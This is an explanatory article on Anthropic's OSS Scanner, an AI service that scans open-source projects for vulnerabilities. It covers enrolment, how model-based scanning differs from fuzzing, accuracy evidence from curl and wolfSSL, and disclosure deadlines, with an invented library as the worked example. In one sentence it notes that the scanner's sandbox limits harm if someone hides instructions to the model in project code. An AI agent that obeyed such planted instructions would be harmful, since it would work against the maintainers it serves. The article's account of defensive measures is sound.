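Anthropic could pay for more people to write reports, but it's much harder to give volunteer maintainers more free time. Some of the second delay is probably deliberate, because Anthropic has promised not to send a project more than it can handle. For a maintainer who is already behind, one confirmed flaw reported next month may be more useful than ten reported today, unless an attacker finds one of them in the meantime.

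An enrolled project avoids both delays, but if Anthropic was holding reports back because the maintainers were overwhelmed, enrolling moves the backlog to them.

### Direct disclosure before OSS Scanner

Anthropic uses the term "direct disclosure" for its earlier practice of sending unreviewed findings to maintainers who asked for them. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,129 of its 1,596 reports this way, or 71%. Mythos Preview rated only 175 of these findings as high or critical. By contrast, the model had rated about nine-tenths of the findings the firms worked on as serious. In practice, Anthropic was using its scarce reviewers for the worst flaws and letting willing maintainers sort through many of the others.

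When Anthropic launched OSS Scanner in October, it said that maintainers who had asked for bulk submissions had received nearly 5,000 unverified reports, according to EconoTimes. The November dashboard has a lower figure of 3,225, or 63% of all the reports Anthropic had sent, after the company stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. This figure may include the first reports from OSS Scanner as well as those sent under the older arrangement.

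Anthropic has also changed how it describes direct disclosure. In May it said this happened when maintainers requested unreviewed findings, and the dashboard's label included the words "at their request". By November it had removed those words from the label and said instead that direct disclosure "also happens" on request. Taken literally, the new wording means some maintainers now get unreviewed reports they never asked for. The change could be careless editing, but a maintainer who hasn't enrolled in OSS Scanner shouldn't assume that a person has checked every report from Anthropic.

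The written policy says that every report "generally reflects a finding that a human security researcher has reviewed and confirmed". That fairly described the plan in February, but almost two-thirds of the reports went out without outside review, so it now describes the programme poorly unless Anthropic's own staff checked far more of them than the dashboard suggests.

Before OSS Scanner launched, maintainers could already get unreviewed findings if they knew to ask and Anthropic agreed. OSS Scanner added a public place to apply, published criteria for joining, and repeated scans, so maintainers no longer need to know somebody at Anthropic or ask again for each new batch.

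## From enrolment to report: how OSS Scanner works

The data-transfer program curl joined OSS Scanner at the end of October 2026 and received 45 vulnerability reports about a week later. Stenberg (2026), who founded curl and still leads it, describes his experience with the service in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. An invented library called Quillcal, which email programs use to read calendar invitations, will illustrate the steps he leaves out.

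### Applying through GitHub

A maintainer applies by opening a pull request, which proposes a change to a GitHub repository owned by Anthropic. The change adds a folder for the maintainer's project with a configuration file called project.yaml, and Anthropic can accept or reject it. According to Cornelißen, the maintainer has to provide the location of the project's code, a contact address and a Dockerfile.

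A Dockerfile is a set of commands that builds a container, a sealed-off environment holding a program and all the other software it needs. Suppose Ines is one of Quillcal's two maintainers. Her Dockerfile installs a compiler and a time-zone library, then builds Quillcal from its source code. She has to include everything Quillcal needs because the scanner has no internet connection and can't download missing software later.

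Anthropic checks by hand that the applicant is a core maintainer. One maintainer can apply for the whole team, as Max Dymond did for curl, and Stenberg says Anthropic enrolled the project quickly. GitHub keeps a public history of who has written and approved a project's code, so most applicants should be easy to check. That history is less useful against a stolen account, because an attacker who had taken over Ines's account would have her history too and could give their own email address as the contact.

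Applications are also public, so anyone can see which projects have joined and guess which maintainers have descriptions of unfixed flaws in their inboxes. This probably adds little risk, since most projects important enough to qualify already receive private security reports.

### Which projects qualify

Anthropic's test for whether a project is established and important is similar to the one used by OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. The OSS-Fuzz criteria include how many people and other projects depend on the software and, especially, how exposed it is to remote attack. A library that reads files or messages from strangers is much more exposed than one that only reads its owner's files.

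Anthropic adds several factors of its own, including the project's age, how often developers update it, its licence, its popularity on GitHub and which sectors rely on it for security. Another is the criticality score, a number between 0 and 1 that software from the Open Source Security Foundation calculates from public signs of activity and use, such as the number of contributors and how often other projects mention the code. The score can undervalue a finished library that hardly changes but that thousands of programs still use, so it seems sensible that Anthropic considers it alongside the other factors.

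New projects don't usually qualify, even if their developers want to build securely from the start. Forks, which are copies of a project that other developers have taken in their own direction, normally don't either, unless they are clearly different from the original and important enough to qualify on their own.

Anthropic encourages maintainers to explain in a sentence why their project matters for security if this isn't obvious. For Quillcal, Ines writes that three popular email programs use the library to open invitations from strangers. Her sentence addresses the two main criteria for OSS-Fuzz, wide use and exposure to untrusted input. An outsider might not guess either from a small repository with few stars.

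Acceptance isn't permanent, since Anthropic can withdraw it at any time, and a project can qualify without having the time to benefit.

### How a language model differs from a fuzzer

OSS Scanner signs up projects the way OSS-Fuzz does, but it searches for flaws differently. OSS-Fuzz runs fuzzers, which start with a few valid inputs, such as calendar invitations, and make small random changes to them. A fuzzer runs the program on each altered file, often thousands of times a second. When a file makes the program run code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer keeps that file and changes it further. Another tool watches the program's memory and stops the program if it reads or writes somewhere it shouldn't. The fuzzer then saves the file that caused the error, which gives the maintainer proof of a bug.

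This is an effective, inexpensive way to find memory errors, and a fuzzer can run unattended for months. But a developer first has to write a fuzz target, a small piece of code that passes the fuzzer's data to the right part of the library. A fuzzer also needs an automatic sign of failure, usually a crash or a hang, and many serious flaws cause neither.

Two flaws on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard show the difference. Both are in cryptography libraries that were among the first projects to join OSS Scanner, although Claude may have found the flaws before the service existed. One is in Botan and lets an attacker bypass its certificate checks completely. A program with this flaw accepts a false certificate without crashing, so an ordinary fuzzer would not detect it.

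The other is in NSS, the library the Firefox browser uses for encrypted connections. When two computers set up such a connection, they can negotiate optional features called extensions. NSS had set aside space for 22 extensions, but there were 23, so the last one could overflow it. A fuzzer could find this flaw in principle, because it is a memory error, but it would have to produce a connection that used all 23 extensions at once, which random changes might not do for a very long time. Someone reading the code could notice that the two numbers don't match.

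Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude, in the company's commercial scanner, reads the source code, works out how the parts of a program interact and follows data from one part to another. OSS Scanner probably does much the same, since it looks for the same kinds of flaw with models from the same family.

In Quillcal, a model might notice that the code copies the invitation's time zone name into a 64-byte buffer. It traces the name back to where Quillcal opens the file and finds that nothing limits the name's length. The model then writes an invitation with a 200-character time zone name and runs Quillcal on it, and the program crashes.

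The last step matters because a model can misread code. For example, it may overlook a check in another file and report an overflow that can never happen. A fuzzer's crash is better evidence than a model's opinion, so a model's report is most useful when it comes with a test that fails as clearly as a crash. For flaws like the one in Botan, the model has to write a test that shows the program accepting something it should refuse, and a person may still have to decide whether the program should refuse it.

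### Inside the scan

The scan runs without internet access, presumably in the environment that the maintainer's Dockerfile builds. This makes sense because the models write and run attacks, and a faulty attack on a copy of Quillcal shouldn't be able to reach a real mail server. The isolation also limits the damage if someone has hidden instructions to the model in the project's code. However, it makes some testing harder, because a program that depends on an outside service needs a substitute inside the container.

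The scan uses several agents, which are models that can carry out a series of actions, such as opening files and running programs. Cornelißen says agents cross-check the findings before Anthropic sends them. For Quillcal, a second agent might rebuild the library from scratch and open the long invitation again. If Quillcal didn't crash, the agent could drop the finding.

Anthropic's *Defending Code Reference Harness* (2026) gives an example of software that uses Claude to find and repair flaws without a person directing each step. Anthropic based it on its work with security teams since the launch of Mythos Preview. But it is a model for others to copy, and OSS Scanner may work differently.

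Cross-checking is least likely to help when all the agents make the same wrong assumption. In one case, the agents let through a report to curl that recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report described.

Maintainers can prevent some wrong assumptions by giving the scanner guidance. Pogorelec reports that they can set the scope of the tests, name the inputs an attacker might control, explain how the project rates severity and describe the patches they would find useful. This lets them explain the project's threat model before the scan instead of in reply to each report.

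Ines tells the scanner to treat every invitation as hostile, because anyone can send one. She tells it to trust Quillcal's settings file, which only the user can change. Without this guidance, the scanner might report that a malformed settings file crashes the program. The crash would be reproducible, but an attacker who could edit the user's settings would already control the account. Ines also asks for small patches, each with a test.

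Curl's experience suggests that severity guidance could make a large difference. Its maintainers agreed that most of the 45 reports described real bugs, but not that those bugs were vulnerabilities. Stenberg doesn't mention giving the scanner any guidance, so this may show what happens without guidance, but it isn't good evidence of how well the scanner follows instructions.

### Which models do the work

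Anthropic and Gooding both say Mythos is one of several models that do the scanning, but there seems to be no public figure for the share of OSS Scanner's findings that comes from Mythos. The model probably isn't named in the reports either, since Stenberg had 45 of them and wrote that he didn't think Anthropic officially says which model it uses.

The dashboard doesn't settle the question either. Its November total includes candidates from Mythos and other Claude models, but the May total, which covered only Mythos Preview, was about 61% as large. So unless Anthropic has removed many of those early candidates, Mythos models produced at least three-fifths of the November total. But that total covers Anthropic's whole disclosure programme, and most of the candidates predate OSS Scanner. Anthropic could use a different mix of models for OSS Scanner, perhaps with cheaper ones doing the more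 routine work.

Mythos found 45 mostly minor problems in curl, which is only weak evidence that it struggles to find serious ones. Cornelißen quotes Stenberg's praise for an earlier, serious finding by the scanner, which Anthropic published at the launch, weeks before curl enrolled. Many other researchers examine curl closely, so few serious flaws may have been left to find.

Ines has to fix the overflow in Quillcal whichever model found it. The mix of models matters more for judging Socket's description of the service as a fast track to Mythos findings. If most reports come from models anybody can use, OSS Scanner mainly saves maintainers the cost and trouble of running their own scans. If most come from Mythos, maintainers get help that would otherwise require vetted access or a commercial product.

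### What arrives by email

curl's first bundle came early on the morning of 5 November in an automated email with the subject line "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". The scanner had rated one of them medium and the other 44 low. The bundle also included 23 ordinary bugs, which the scanner itself didn't consider security problems. Stenberg's team had therefore received 68 findings at once, and when he wrote about them on 18 November it hadn't yet analysed the 23 ordinary bugs.

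The findings came in a tarball, a single file that packs many others together. Each finding had its own text report and a reproducer, and many had a suggested patch. Cornelißen gives a similar list and adds that, where possible, a report identifies the change that introduced the flaw.

For the overflow in Quillcal, the explanation gives the file and line where the program copies the time-zone name. It describes how a long name in an invitation reaches that line, what an attacker could do with the flaw, and the scanner's assessment of its severity. Ines can compare this with the code and with her own idea of who might attack the library. This may take her longer than it should. Stenberg found the reports far too long, even for simple problems, and thinks people still write them much better.

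The reproducer for Quillcal is the invitation with the 200-character name and a command that opens it. Ines runs the command and sees the crash, so she knows the bug exists even if she hasn't finished reading the explanation. After she changes the code, she can run the command again to check whether the crash is gone.

To find the change that introduced the flaw, the scanner can use bisection, a search that repeatedly halves the project's history. Suppose Quillcal's developers have made 4,000 changes. The scanner builds the version halfway through and runs the reproducer. If that version crashes, the flaw is at least that old, so the scanner searches the earlier half; otherwise, it searches the later half. Twelve tests are enough, because halving 4,000 twelve times leaves a single change. Bisection works only if the old versions still build and the reproducer still runs on them, which may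 be why Anthropic doesn't promise to identify the change for every finding.

Ines can use the result to identify which releases contain the flaw, information she needs for the public advisory. curl's maintainers still seem to have had some of this work to do. Stenberg doesn't mention receiving bisection results, and he asks readers to help establish exactly when the confirmed vulnerabilities entered the code.

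The suggested patch for Quillcal rejects any time-zone name longer than 63 characters. It stops the overflow, and the reproducer no longer crashes the program. But suppose a popular calendar program legitimately uses longer names. The patch would make Quillcal refuse invitations containing those names, and the reproducer wouldn't reveal the new problem. Ines decides to make the space grow to fit the name instead. Stenberg says a few of the patches for curl were almost exactly right, but more often his team had to work through the report and write the fix themselves.

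curl also had to move the reports to where its developers work. Stenberg used a script and a good deal of manual effort to turn each one into a GitHub issue, and he spread this over several days to avoid swamping the team. The search he links to for these issues uses "ANT-2026", the prefix on the identifiers in Anthropic's dashboard. OSS Scanner's findings therefore probably go into the same records as the company's other disclosures, and the dashboard's totals may include them.

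curl received its reports about a week, or a little more, after applying. This is hard to compare with the reviewed route, because the outside firms start with the findings that look most serious and might not have reached 44 low-rated findings for years. OSS Scanner got curl its reports sooner, including many that the project might otherwise never have received from Anthropic.

### Later scans, pausing and leaving

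Anthropic promises "regular security scans" but doesn't say how often it will run them. Widely used software may get more frequent scans, so Quillcal may wait longer than curl for its second scan.

Scanning doesn't have to take long. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many widely used open-source projects, scanned 230 of its repositories in three days in August, according to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale*. It used Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, not OSS Scanner. Anthropic's costs and priorities may differ from Apache's, but scanning time is unlikely to stop Anthropic from rescanning projects every few weeks.

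Repeat scans also look for flaws that earlier ones missed, so a project can receive a new bundle even if nobody has changed its code. A model may investigate differently each time, and Anthropic expects the service to improve as its models do. Even if Ines fixes everything in her first bundle, a scan with a stronger model could produce another twenty reports in the spring.

Anthropic's service page has an entry on sending feedback about findings. Ines, for example, might usefully tell Anthropic that the scanner keeps reporting crashes from files that only the user can edit. If Anthropic acts on it, the next bundle should be smaller and more relevant. Stenberg had received only one bundle when he wrote, so he couldn't say whether the scanner learns from a project's earlier verdicts.

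A maintainer can pause the reports by opening another pull request that adds the line "disabled: true" to the project's configuration. The rest of the setup stays in place, which would suit Ines if her co-maintainer were away for two months. To leave OSS Scanner altogether, she would delete the project's folder, again through a pull request. Neither step deals with the reports already in her inbox.

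A project that leaves OSS Scanner goes back to the reviewed route, and Anthropic can still examine its code. Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain as trivial as those in the first bundle.

### How many projects have joined

Interest was strong from the start. The repository had received 116 pull requests by 9 October, the day after the launch. A day later, Cornelißen found nine projects listed there:

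- Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network
- Botan and NSS, the two cryptography libraries
- Homebrew, which installs software on Macs
- libheif, which reads a common format for phone photos
- NestJS, a framework for building web services
- nvm, which switches between versions of Node.js
- Nuclei and ZMap, two scanning tools that security researchers use

Not all of these projects would suit a fuzzer. libheif is an ideal target because it has to decode complicated files from untrusted sources. nvm is a shell script, a list of commands for the operating system, and has no memory of its own to overflow. A model can still read it and look for other flaws, such as a way to make it run an attacker's command.

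Anthropic had been accepting applications for only two days and checks each one by hand, so the small number of projects listed doesn't mean that it had turned down the other applicants. Some pull requests may also have been duplicates or corrections.

curl's application at the end of October was pull request 1191, which could easily give the impression that more than a thousand projects had applied. But GitHub numbers pull requests and issues in a single sequence, so the figure includes every question and complaint that people had posted. Maintainers also use pull requests to change their settings. Together with the count from 9 October, the number shows only that the repository had received somewhere between 117 and 1,191 pull requests by then. The number of projects that Anthropic had accepted could be much lower.

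An early version of the scanner had already examined many more than nine projects before the launch. Anthropic's early quality check used findings from 48 projects, according to Pogorelec. Those projects hadn't necessarily asked to join, and they don't count as enrolments.

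## How accurate the unreviewed reports are

Before the launch, penetration testers checked 97 of the scanner's findings from those 48 projects and rejected one. In November, curl's maintainers reviewed their 45 reports and decided that 40 didn't describe vulnerabilities. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the testers checked findings of high or critical severity, while nearly all of curl's were low, and most of the reports that curl's maintainers rejected still described real bugs.

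### The test before launch

The testers normally check Anthropic's findings on the reviewed route, so they could judge the scanner's findings by the usual standard. Pogorelec reports that 85 of the 97 findings met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure. Another 11 were real but duplicated a known issue or another finding, and one was invalid.

The scanner's accuracy therefore depends on how one counts the duplicates. Of the 97 findings, 96 (99%) described real flaws, including the duplicates. A maintainer may care more about the 85 (88%) that were new and worth disclosing.

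A sample of 97 leaves some room for luck. A 95% Wilson interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such samples. For the 88% figure it runs from about 80% to 93%, and for the 99% figure from about 94% to 99.8%. (The simpler formula in most introductory textbooks would put the top of the second range at 101%, which is why the Wilson method is better for rates this close to 100%.)

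Both ranges are probably too narrow, because the method treats the findings as independent. The sample has about two findings per project, and one mistake about how a project works may make both wrong. In the extreme case where findings from the same project were always right or wrong together, the sample would be equivalent to only about 48 independent findings, and the range around 88% would be roughly 75% to 94%.

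Anthropic expects more than 90% of the service's findings to be true positives, a forecast that Cornelißen attributes to the Cyber Mission announcement. Anthropic's dashboard counts duplicates as true positives. If the forecast does too, the test comfortably supports it, at least for serious findings, and so does the 94.2% rate on the reviewed route. If the forecast covers only new findings fit for disclosure, the test's 88% falls slightly short, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above 90%.

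Anthropic's forecast of 90% is a little odd, given that it had scored 99%. The company may have been cautious. It may also have expected the less serious findings, which the testers didn't check, to be wrong more often.

The test's biggest gap is that it gives no accuracy figure for medium and low findings, which Cornelißen points out create much of the routine triage work. He also notes that the testers examined an early version of the scanner and were working for Anthropic. The current version could well be better, but a change that helps the scanner find more flaws can also produce more false alarms.

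The testers have ties to Anthropic, which doesn't mean that they were lenient. But they know less about each project than its maintainers do, and Anthropic acknowledges that its outside reviewers sometimes wrongly confirm or reject a finding. The company therefore treats the number of patches as a more reliable measure than the true positive rate, although patches take much longer to appear.

The test also doesn't measure how many flaws the scanner missed. A scanner that reported only the most obvious flaw in each project could be right 99% of the time and still miss nearly all the others. To measure this, testers could run the scanner on old versions of programs whose flaws are now known and count how many it finds, though the models may have seen some of those flaws in training, which could inflate the count. Until someone runs this test, maintainers can't conclude from an empty bundle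 that their project is secure.

### What maintainers said at the launch

Anthropic released statements from maintainers with the test results. In one, quoted by Cornelißen, Todd Ouska of wolfSSL said that all but two of the 74 reports wolfSSL received were valid and that five became CVEs.

That makes 97% of the reports valid, while the CVEs amount to only about 7% of them. The CVE share is a rough guide to how many reports described vulnerabilities, because projects can fix a flaw without requesting a CVE, and one flaw can receive two. wolfSSL probably received more reports from Anthropic than Ouska's 74. The company's dashboard lists 13 CVEs for the library, including the one for the certificate flaw.

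According to Pogorelec, Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation found Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, as good as those written by people and sometimes better. He called the AI reports his project had received about 18 months earlier "appalling". He especially valued reports that came with a working exploit, because an engineer could verify them right away.

According to Cornelißen, Stenberg said the scanner had found "one of the worst curl vulnerabilities reported in the last few years". One such discovery could justify many dull reports, but other maintainers can't infer from it how many to expect.

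Anthropic chose these statements for a product launch, and it had little reason to include a maintainer who had found the reports useless. The statements also describe reports that the projects received before the service opened. The projects aren't typical either, since Cornelißen names PostgreSQL, OpenSSL and curl as examples of projects that already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. Their developers can dismiss a bad report quickly, so they are probably more forgiving of one. The statements are good evidence that the scanner can produce excellent reports, but we can't infer much from them about how often it does.

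### What curl found in November

Stenberg's blog post of 18 November is more useful, because he wrote it after the launch and gave a verdict on every report in the bundle. Stenberg and his colleagues accepted five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as "just a bug", meaning that curl did something wrong but an attacker couldn't realistically benefit. Three weren't bugs. The last was the report whose patch would have created the flaw it described.

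So 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified a real problem, and 11% identified a vulnerability.

| Findings | Number | Real problem | Stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before launch, high and critical only | 97 | 96 (99%) | 85 (88%) were new and met the disclosure criteria |
| wolfSSL | 74 | 72 (97%) | 5 CVEs (about 7%) |
| curl | 45 | 41 (91%) | 5 (11%) accepted as vulnerabilities |

The percentages in the last column aren't directly comparable because they use three different standards. But for both wolfSSL and curl, most of the reports held up and few led to a recognised vulnerability. The 88% in the first row doesn't mean that nine-tenths of a whole bundle will need security advisories.

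curl's standard is stricter than it used to be. The project has been raising the bar for a low-severity vulnerability, and it now treats more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs. Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

This probably explains only part of the low rate. About 43% of the reports that curl received from other sources earlier in 2026 turned out to be "just a bug", compared with 80% of the scanner's. The scanner's reports were also less likely than the year's average to describe a vulnerability. Stenberg concludes that they were of high quality but that the scanner classified issues as vulnerabilities far too readily.

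He adds that many of the problems were theoretical. People usually report a bug because curl did something they didn't expect, whereas the scanner found bugs that no user had run into. The lack of complaints suggests that many of these bugs would never have caused trouble, but it doesn't make them harmless, because an attacker may go looking for them.

Still, the maintainers thought most of them worth fixing. By 18 November, less than two weeks after the email arrived, they had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems. This is good evidence that the reports were accurate, since Stenberg had no reason to spend his team's time on false reports for Anthropic's benefit.

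Earlier coverage used incomplete results. On 9 November VulnCheck counted 34 published curl reports, of which the maintainers had found 19 not to be vulnerabilities, confirmed six and not yet assessed nine. Two days later Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gave the first two figures but described all 34 as analysed. The final count of confirmed vulnerabilities was five, so the maintainers must have changed their minds about at least one of the six, which suggests that these cases can be hard to judge even for the people who know curl best.

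Anthropic's true positive rate can include bugs that a maintainer considers harmless. VulnCheck argued that curl's rejections call that rate into question, but most of the rejected reports could still count as true positives. With those bugs counted, curl's bundle had a true positive rate of 91%, almost exactly what Anthropic forecast. The rejections do show that a maintainer shouldn't assume they'll agree that a "true positive" is a vulnerability.

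### Inflated severity and misread threat models

The scanner was better at finding problems in curl than at judging their severity. The maintainers lowered its one medium rating to low, agreed with four of its low ratings, and decided that the remaining 40 findings had no security severity.

The outside firms had found the same tendency to overrate severity among findings rated high or critical. eWeek reported in May that 90.6% of those reviewed by then were valid. Only 62.4% were both valid and that serious, so Mythos Preview had overrated about three in ten of the real flaws. Newer models may do better, but with OSS Scanner nobody corrects the rating before the maintainer sees it.

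A model can easily overrate a flaw because it lacks information about how people use the software. Suppose the scanner rates the overflow in Quillcal as critical because anyone can email an invitation. Ines knows that all three email programs that use Quillcal reject time-zone names longer than 40 characters before passing on the file. The overflow is real, and she should fix it in case a fourth program doesn't check the length. But it isn't an emergency, which the scanner couldn't have determined from Quillcal's code alone.

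The scanner makes a more basic mistake when it misreads the threat model, which is what the project is trying to protect against. An example would be a report that a malformed settings file crashes Quillcal. A reproducer can make this sort of error worse by making a weak report more convincing than it should be.

Anthropic acknowledges both problems, and Cornelißen adds that maintainers had complained about exaggerated severity. In its agreement with maintainers, Anthropic also warns that a report may describe something harmless as a vulnerability or suggest a patch that breaks the software. Anthropic lets maintainers give guidance before a scan to reduce these errors, but it doesn't promise to eliminate them.

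There is some evidence that this works. *not a security issue* (2026), a blog post from May, credits a list of exclusions for the results of an earlier scan of curl. Each entry describes a pattern that doesn't qualify as a vulnerability and explains why, so a reader or a model can apply the rule to similar cases. Ines could write that a crash caused by the settings file doesn't qualify, because anyone who can edit that file already controls the user's account. The same reasoning would cover a file of saved preferences that she forgot to mention.

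Such a list reflects the project's threat model, which fits into three or four paragraphs for most projects, according to the post. Maintainers usually write the exclusions first, adding one whenever a bad report annoys them, and work out the general principle later.

The Apache Software Foundation based each of its August scans on the project's threat model. It reports few false positives and some critical vulnerabilities. Apache hadn't customised Anthropic's scanning software and started the scans with simple prompts, so an elaborate setup can't explain the results. The threat models let maintainers exclude out-of-scope findings and keep the AI model from rediscovering their deliberate decisions.

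Apache's account is more independent than a quotation in a launch post, though Apache was taking part in Project Glasswing. Threat models may not be the main reason Apache's results differed from curl's, because Apache scanned different software with a different tool, and curl's code has had far more scrutiny than most. Curl might still have had fewer trivial reports if it had supplied a threat model.

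Guidance can also become outdated. If Ines excludes the settings file and a later version of Quillcal starts downloading it from a server, the scanner may miss a serious flaw. Giving the reason for an exclusion is safer than giving a bare instruction, since the model then has some chance of detecting that the reason no longer applies.

### The November correction

In its update of 2 November, Anthropic lowered its count of findings disclosed directly to maintainers from 4,824 to 3,225, a drop of about a third. Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting many findings because they were duplicates of others. It also stopped counting some findings that it had withdrawn.

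Duplicates account for most of the drop. VulnCheck found 419 withdrawn entries in the ledger in November. Even if the old total included all of them, at least 1,180 of the 1,599 removed findings were duplicates. The number is probably higher, because many of the withdrawn entries may never have been in that total and any new reports sent in October would have partly offset the drop.

The correction shows that Anthropic had told maintainers about far fewer separate flaws than its earlier total suggested, though they had still received just as many reports. If the scanner describes Quillcal's overflow once at the line that copies the name and again at the function that opens the invitation, Ines gets two reports and has to work out that one change will fix both. The nearly 5,000 reports that Anthropic mentioned at the launch are therefore a poor measure of how many flaws it found, though the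 figure may be a fair count of the reports it sent.

In the test before launch, only 11 of the 97 findings were duplicates, and some of those duplicated issues that other people had already found. The small sample from each project may explain the gap. The testers had about two findings per project, so they were much less likely to see both reports of the same issue than a maintainer who receives the whole bundle. If they checked the findings against Anthropic's full records, however, the gap must have another cause, perhaps the lower-severity findings that the test left out.

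The correction reveals very little about false alarms. Both reports are right if the overflow in Quillcal is real and wrong if the scanner misread the code, so removing one changes the total without showing which is the case. Withdrawals are slightly more informative because they can be retractions. But Anthropic also withdraws a finding when it duplicates a known issue or when an edit to its details creates a new ledger entry. And a false report stays in the total until somebody notices the mistake and Anthropic acts on it.

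Anthropic's true positive rate rose while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated, which Garrity found odd. Both can happen because the rate covers only reviewed findings and counts duplicates of real bugs as true positives. Garrity is still right that the rate is a poor summary of the whole programme. Five reports of the same flaw could count as five true positives, and the rate excludes the direct reports, which Anthropic's dashboard labels "May contain false positives".

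Poireault's account of the same analysis errs in Anthropic's favour. He subtracts duplicates and withdrawn findings from the ledger's 7,349 entries and describes the remaining 5,276 as validated, real and unique, but no one has validated them all. Anthropic sent most of its reports without an outside check, and a finding can stay in the ledger only because nobody has yet shown it to be wrong.

The ledger may never show how many direct reports the maintainers rejected. It has a field for the maintainer's severity rating, but Anthropic usually takes that rating from a published security advisory. When maintainers decide that a report describes just a bug and not a vulnerability, as curl's did 36 times, they have no reason to publish an advisory.

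## Deadlines, secrecy and legal terms

Anthropic sets a deadline for reports that a person has checked, but not for those produced only by a model. This seems reasonable, since 40 of curl's 45 reports didn't describe vulnerabilities. But the other five did, and in November Anthropic argued that flaws no longer stay secret as long as they used to.

### Deadlines on the reviewed route

Anthropic currently gives a maintainer 90 days from the date of a reviewed report before publishing the flaw. That is normally enough for a small team to write, test and release a fix. If no fix comes, publication at least lets users protect themselves. For example, someone whose email program relies on Quillcal could stop the program from opening invitations automatically, but they would first need to know about the problem.

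Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets much shorter deadlines for reports sent on or after 1 January 2027. If Ines received a report of a serious flaw on 31 December, she would have until 31 March. If it arrived a day later, she would have until 31 January.

| Days allowed | Reports sent before 2027 | Reports sent from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| To fix a high or critical flaw | 90 | 30 |
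| To fix any other flaw | 90 | 45 |
| To fix a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 | 7 |
| For a first reply, before Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator | 30 | 15 |
| Between a patch and full technical details | 45 | 30 |

The limit is so short for a flaw under attack because attackers already know about it, and secrecy only hides it from their targets. The outside coordinator in the table helps the finder reach a maintainer who hasn't answered.

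Anthropic may give maintainers 14 more days if they are making progress and ask for an extension, or seven more if the flaw is under attack. It also generally accepts the maintainer's view of severity, so a maintainer who persuades Anthropic that a "high" flaw is really medium gets 45 days instead of 30. This safeguard is useful because the models often overrate flaws. For fixes that can't be rushed, such as a change to an internet standard, Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable.

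The rule in the last row of the table gives maintainers a reason to finish on time. If Ines releases a patch on day 29, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users can install the new version. If she misses the deadline without an extension, Anthropic can publish the details before her users have a patch.

### Why the window is shrinking

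Anthropic says the 90-day window was based on the assumptions that people write fixes at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Models can now help with the fixes, and when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

The company says it is seeing more of these rediscoveries but doesn't give a rate. VulnCheck counted 18 published findings that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them, though some of the fixes may have been side effects of other changes.

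Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, is also shortening its disclosure deadline, but more slowly. It will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). Maintainers who hoped Anthropic's change was an exception should probably plan for 30 days.

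Anthropic hasn't always enforced its deadlines, though. It still holds unpublished reports of high and critical flaws that are more than 90 days old. It is now giving the maintainers another 30 days, so some flaws will have stayed secret for at least 120 days under a 90-day policy. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws have already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one. A shorter deadline will change little if Anthropic keeps making exceptions on this scale.

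### One finding on both routes

OSS Scanner's unreviewed reports don't start a clock. One can start later, if Anthropic validates the finding and tells the maintainer.

Anthropic said in November that the new deadlines won't apply to findings without human review, including OSS Scanner's. Zorz noted that Anthropic didn't say which deadline does apply. The old 90-day deadline is unlikely to still cover these findings, because Anthropic wrote its disclosure policy for reports that a person has confirmed.

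Suppose a model finds the overflow in Quillcal on 11 January 2027 and rates its severity high. A security firm confirms it in May, and Anthropic notifies Ines on 1 June. The table shows what happens if Quillcal has joined OSS Scanner and if it hasn't.

| Date in 2027 | Quillcal is enrolled | Quillcal isn't enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Ines receives an unreviewed report with no deadline | The finding joins the queue and Ines hears nothing |
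| 1 June | Anthropic tells her that a reviewer has confirmed the flaw, and the 30 days begin | She receives her first report, and the 30 days begin |
| 16 June | Anthropic may contact a coordinator if she hasn't replied | The same |
| 1 July | The deadline | The same |
| 15 July | The deadline if she gets an extension | The same |

The deadline is 1 July either way, but enrolling gives Ines 141 more days to work on the flaw. The extra time may be the service's best feature for a maintainer who reads her reports promptly, and it becomes more valuable as the official window shrinks.

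The finding may also never reach a reviewer. The backlog makes this quite likely if the finding is rated low. Ines would then have the report with no deadline if she had enrolled, and might never hear about the flaw if she hadn't.

The deadline is less clear for reports sent in 2026 but validated in 2027. If Anthropic validates one of curl's November 2026 reports in February 2027, the maintainers might have 90 days or only 45, depending on which message counts as the report. The second message is the more natural choice because the deadline is counted from it.

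### Should an unchecked report have a deadline?

The best argument for the rule is that a deadline on an unchecked claim would be unfair. If Anthropic had put a 45-day limit on all of curl's reports, the maintainers would have had to disprove 40 supposed vulnerabilities by 20 December or see Anthropic publish them. Publishing a false claim can also harm companies that use the software, because they may spend money on an emergency that doesn't exist. It would also be odd to offer volunteers a free service and then threaten to publish its mistaken reports.

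A real flaw is just as dangerous whether or not a reviewer has looked at it. Suppose Ines is ill in January and overlooks the email with the Quillcal report. Nothing in the rule ensures that she is reminded. Her users don't know about the flaw, so they can't protect themselves, and an attacker with a good model could find it in February. Anthropic's argument for shorter deadlines applies here too. If a flaw can't be expected to stay private for 90 days, leaving a report in an inbox with no deadline is hardly safe.

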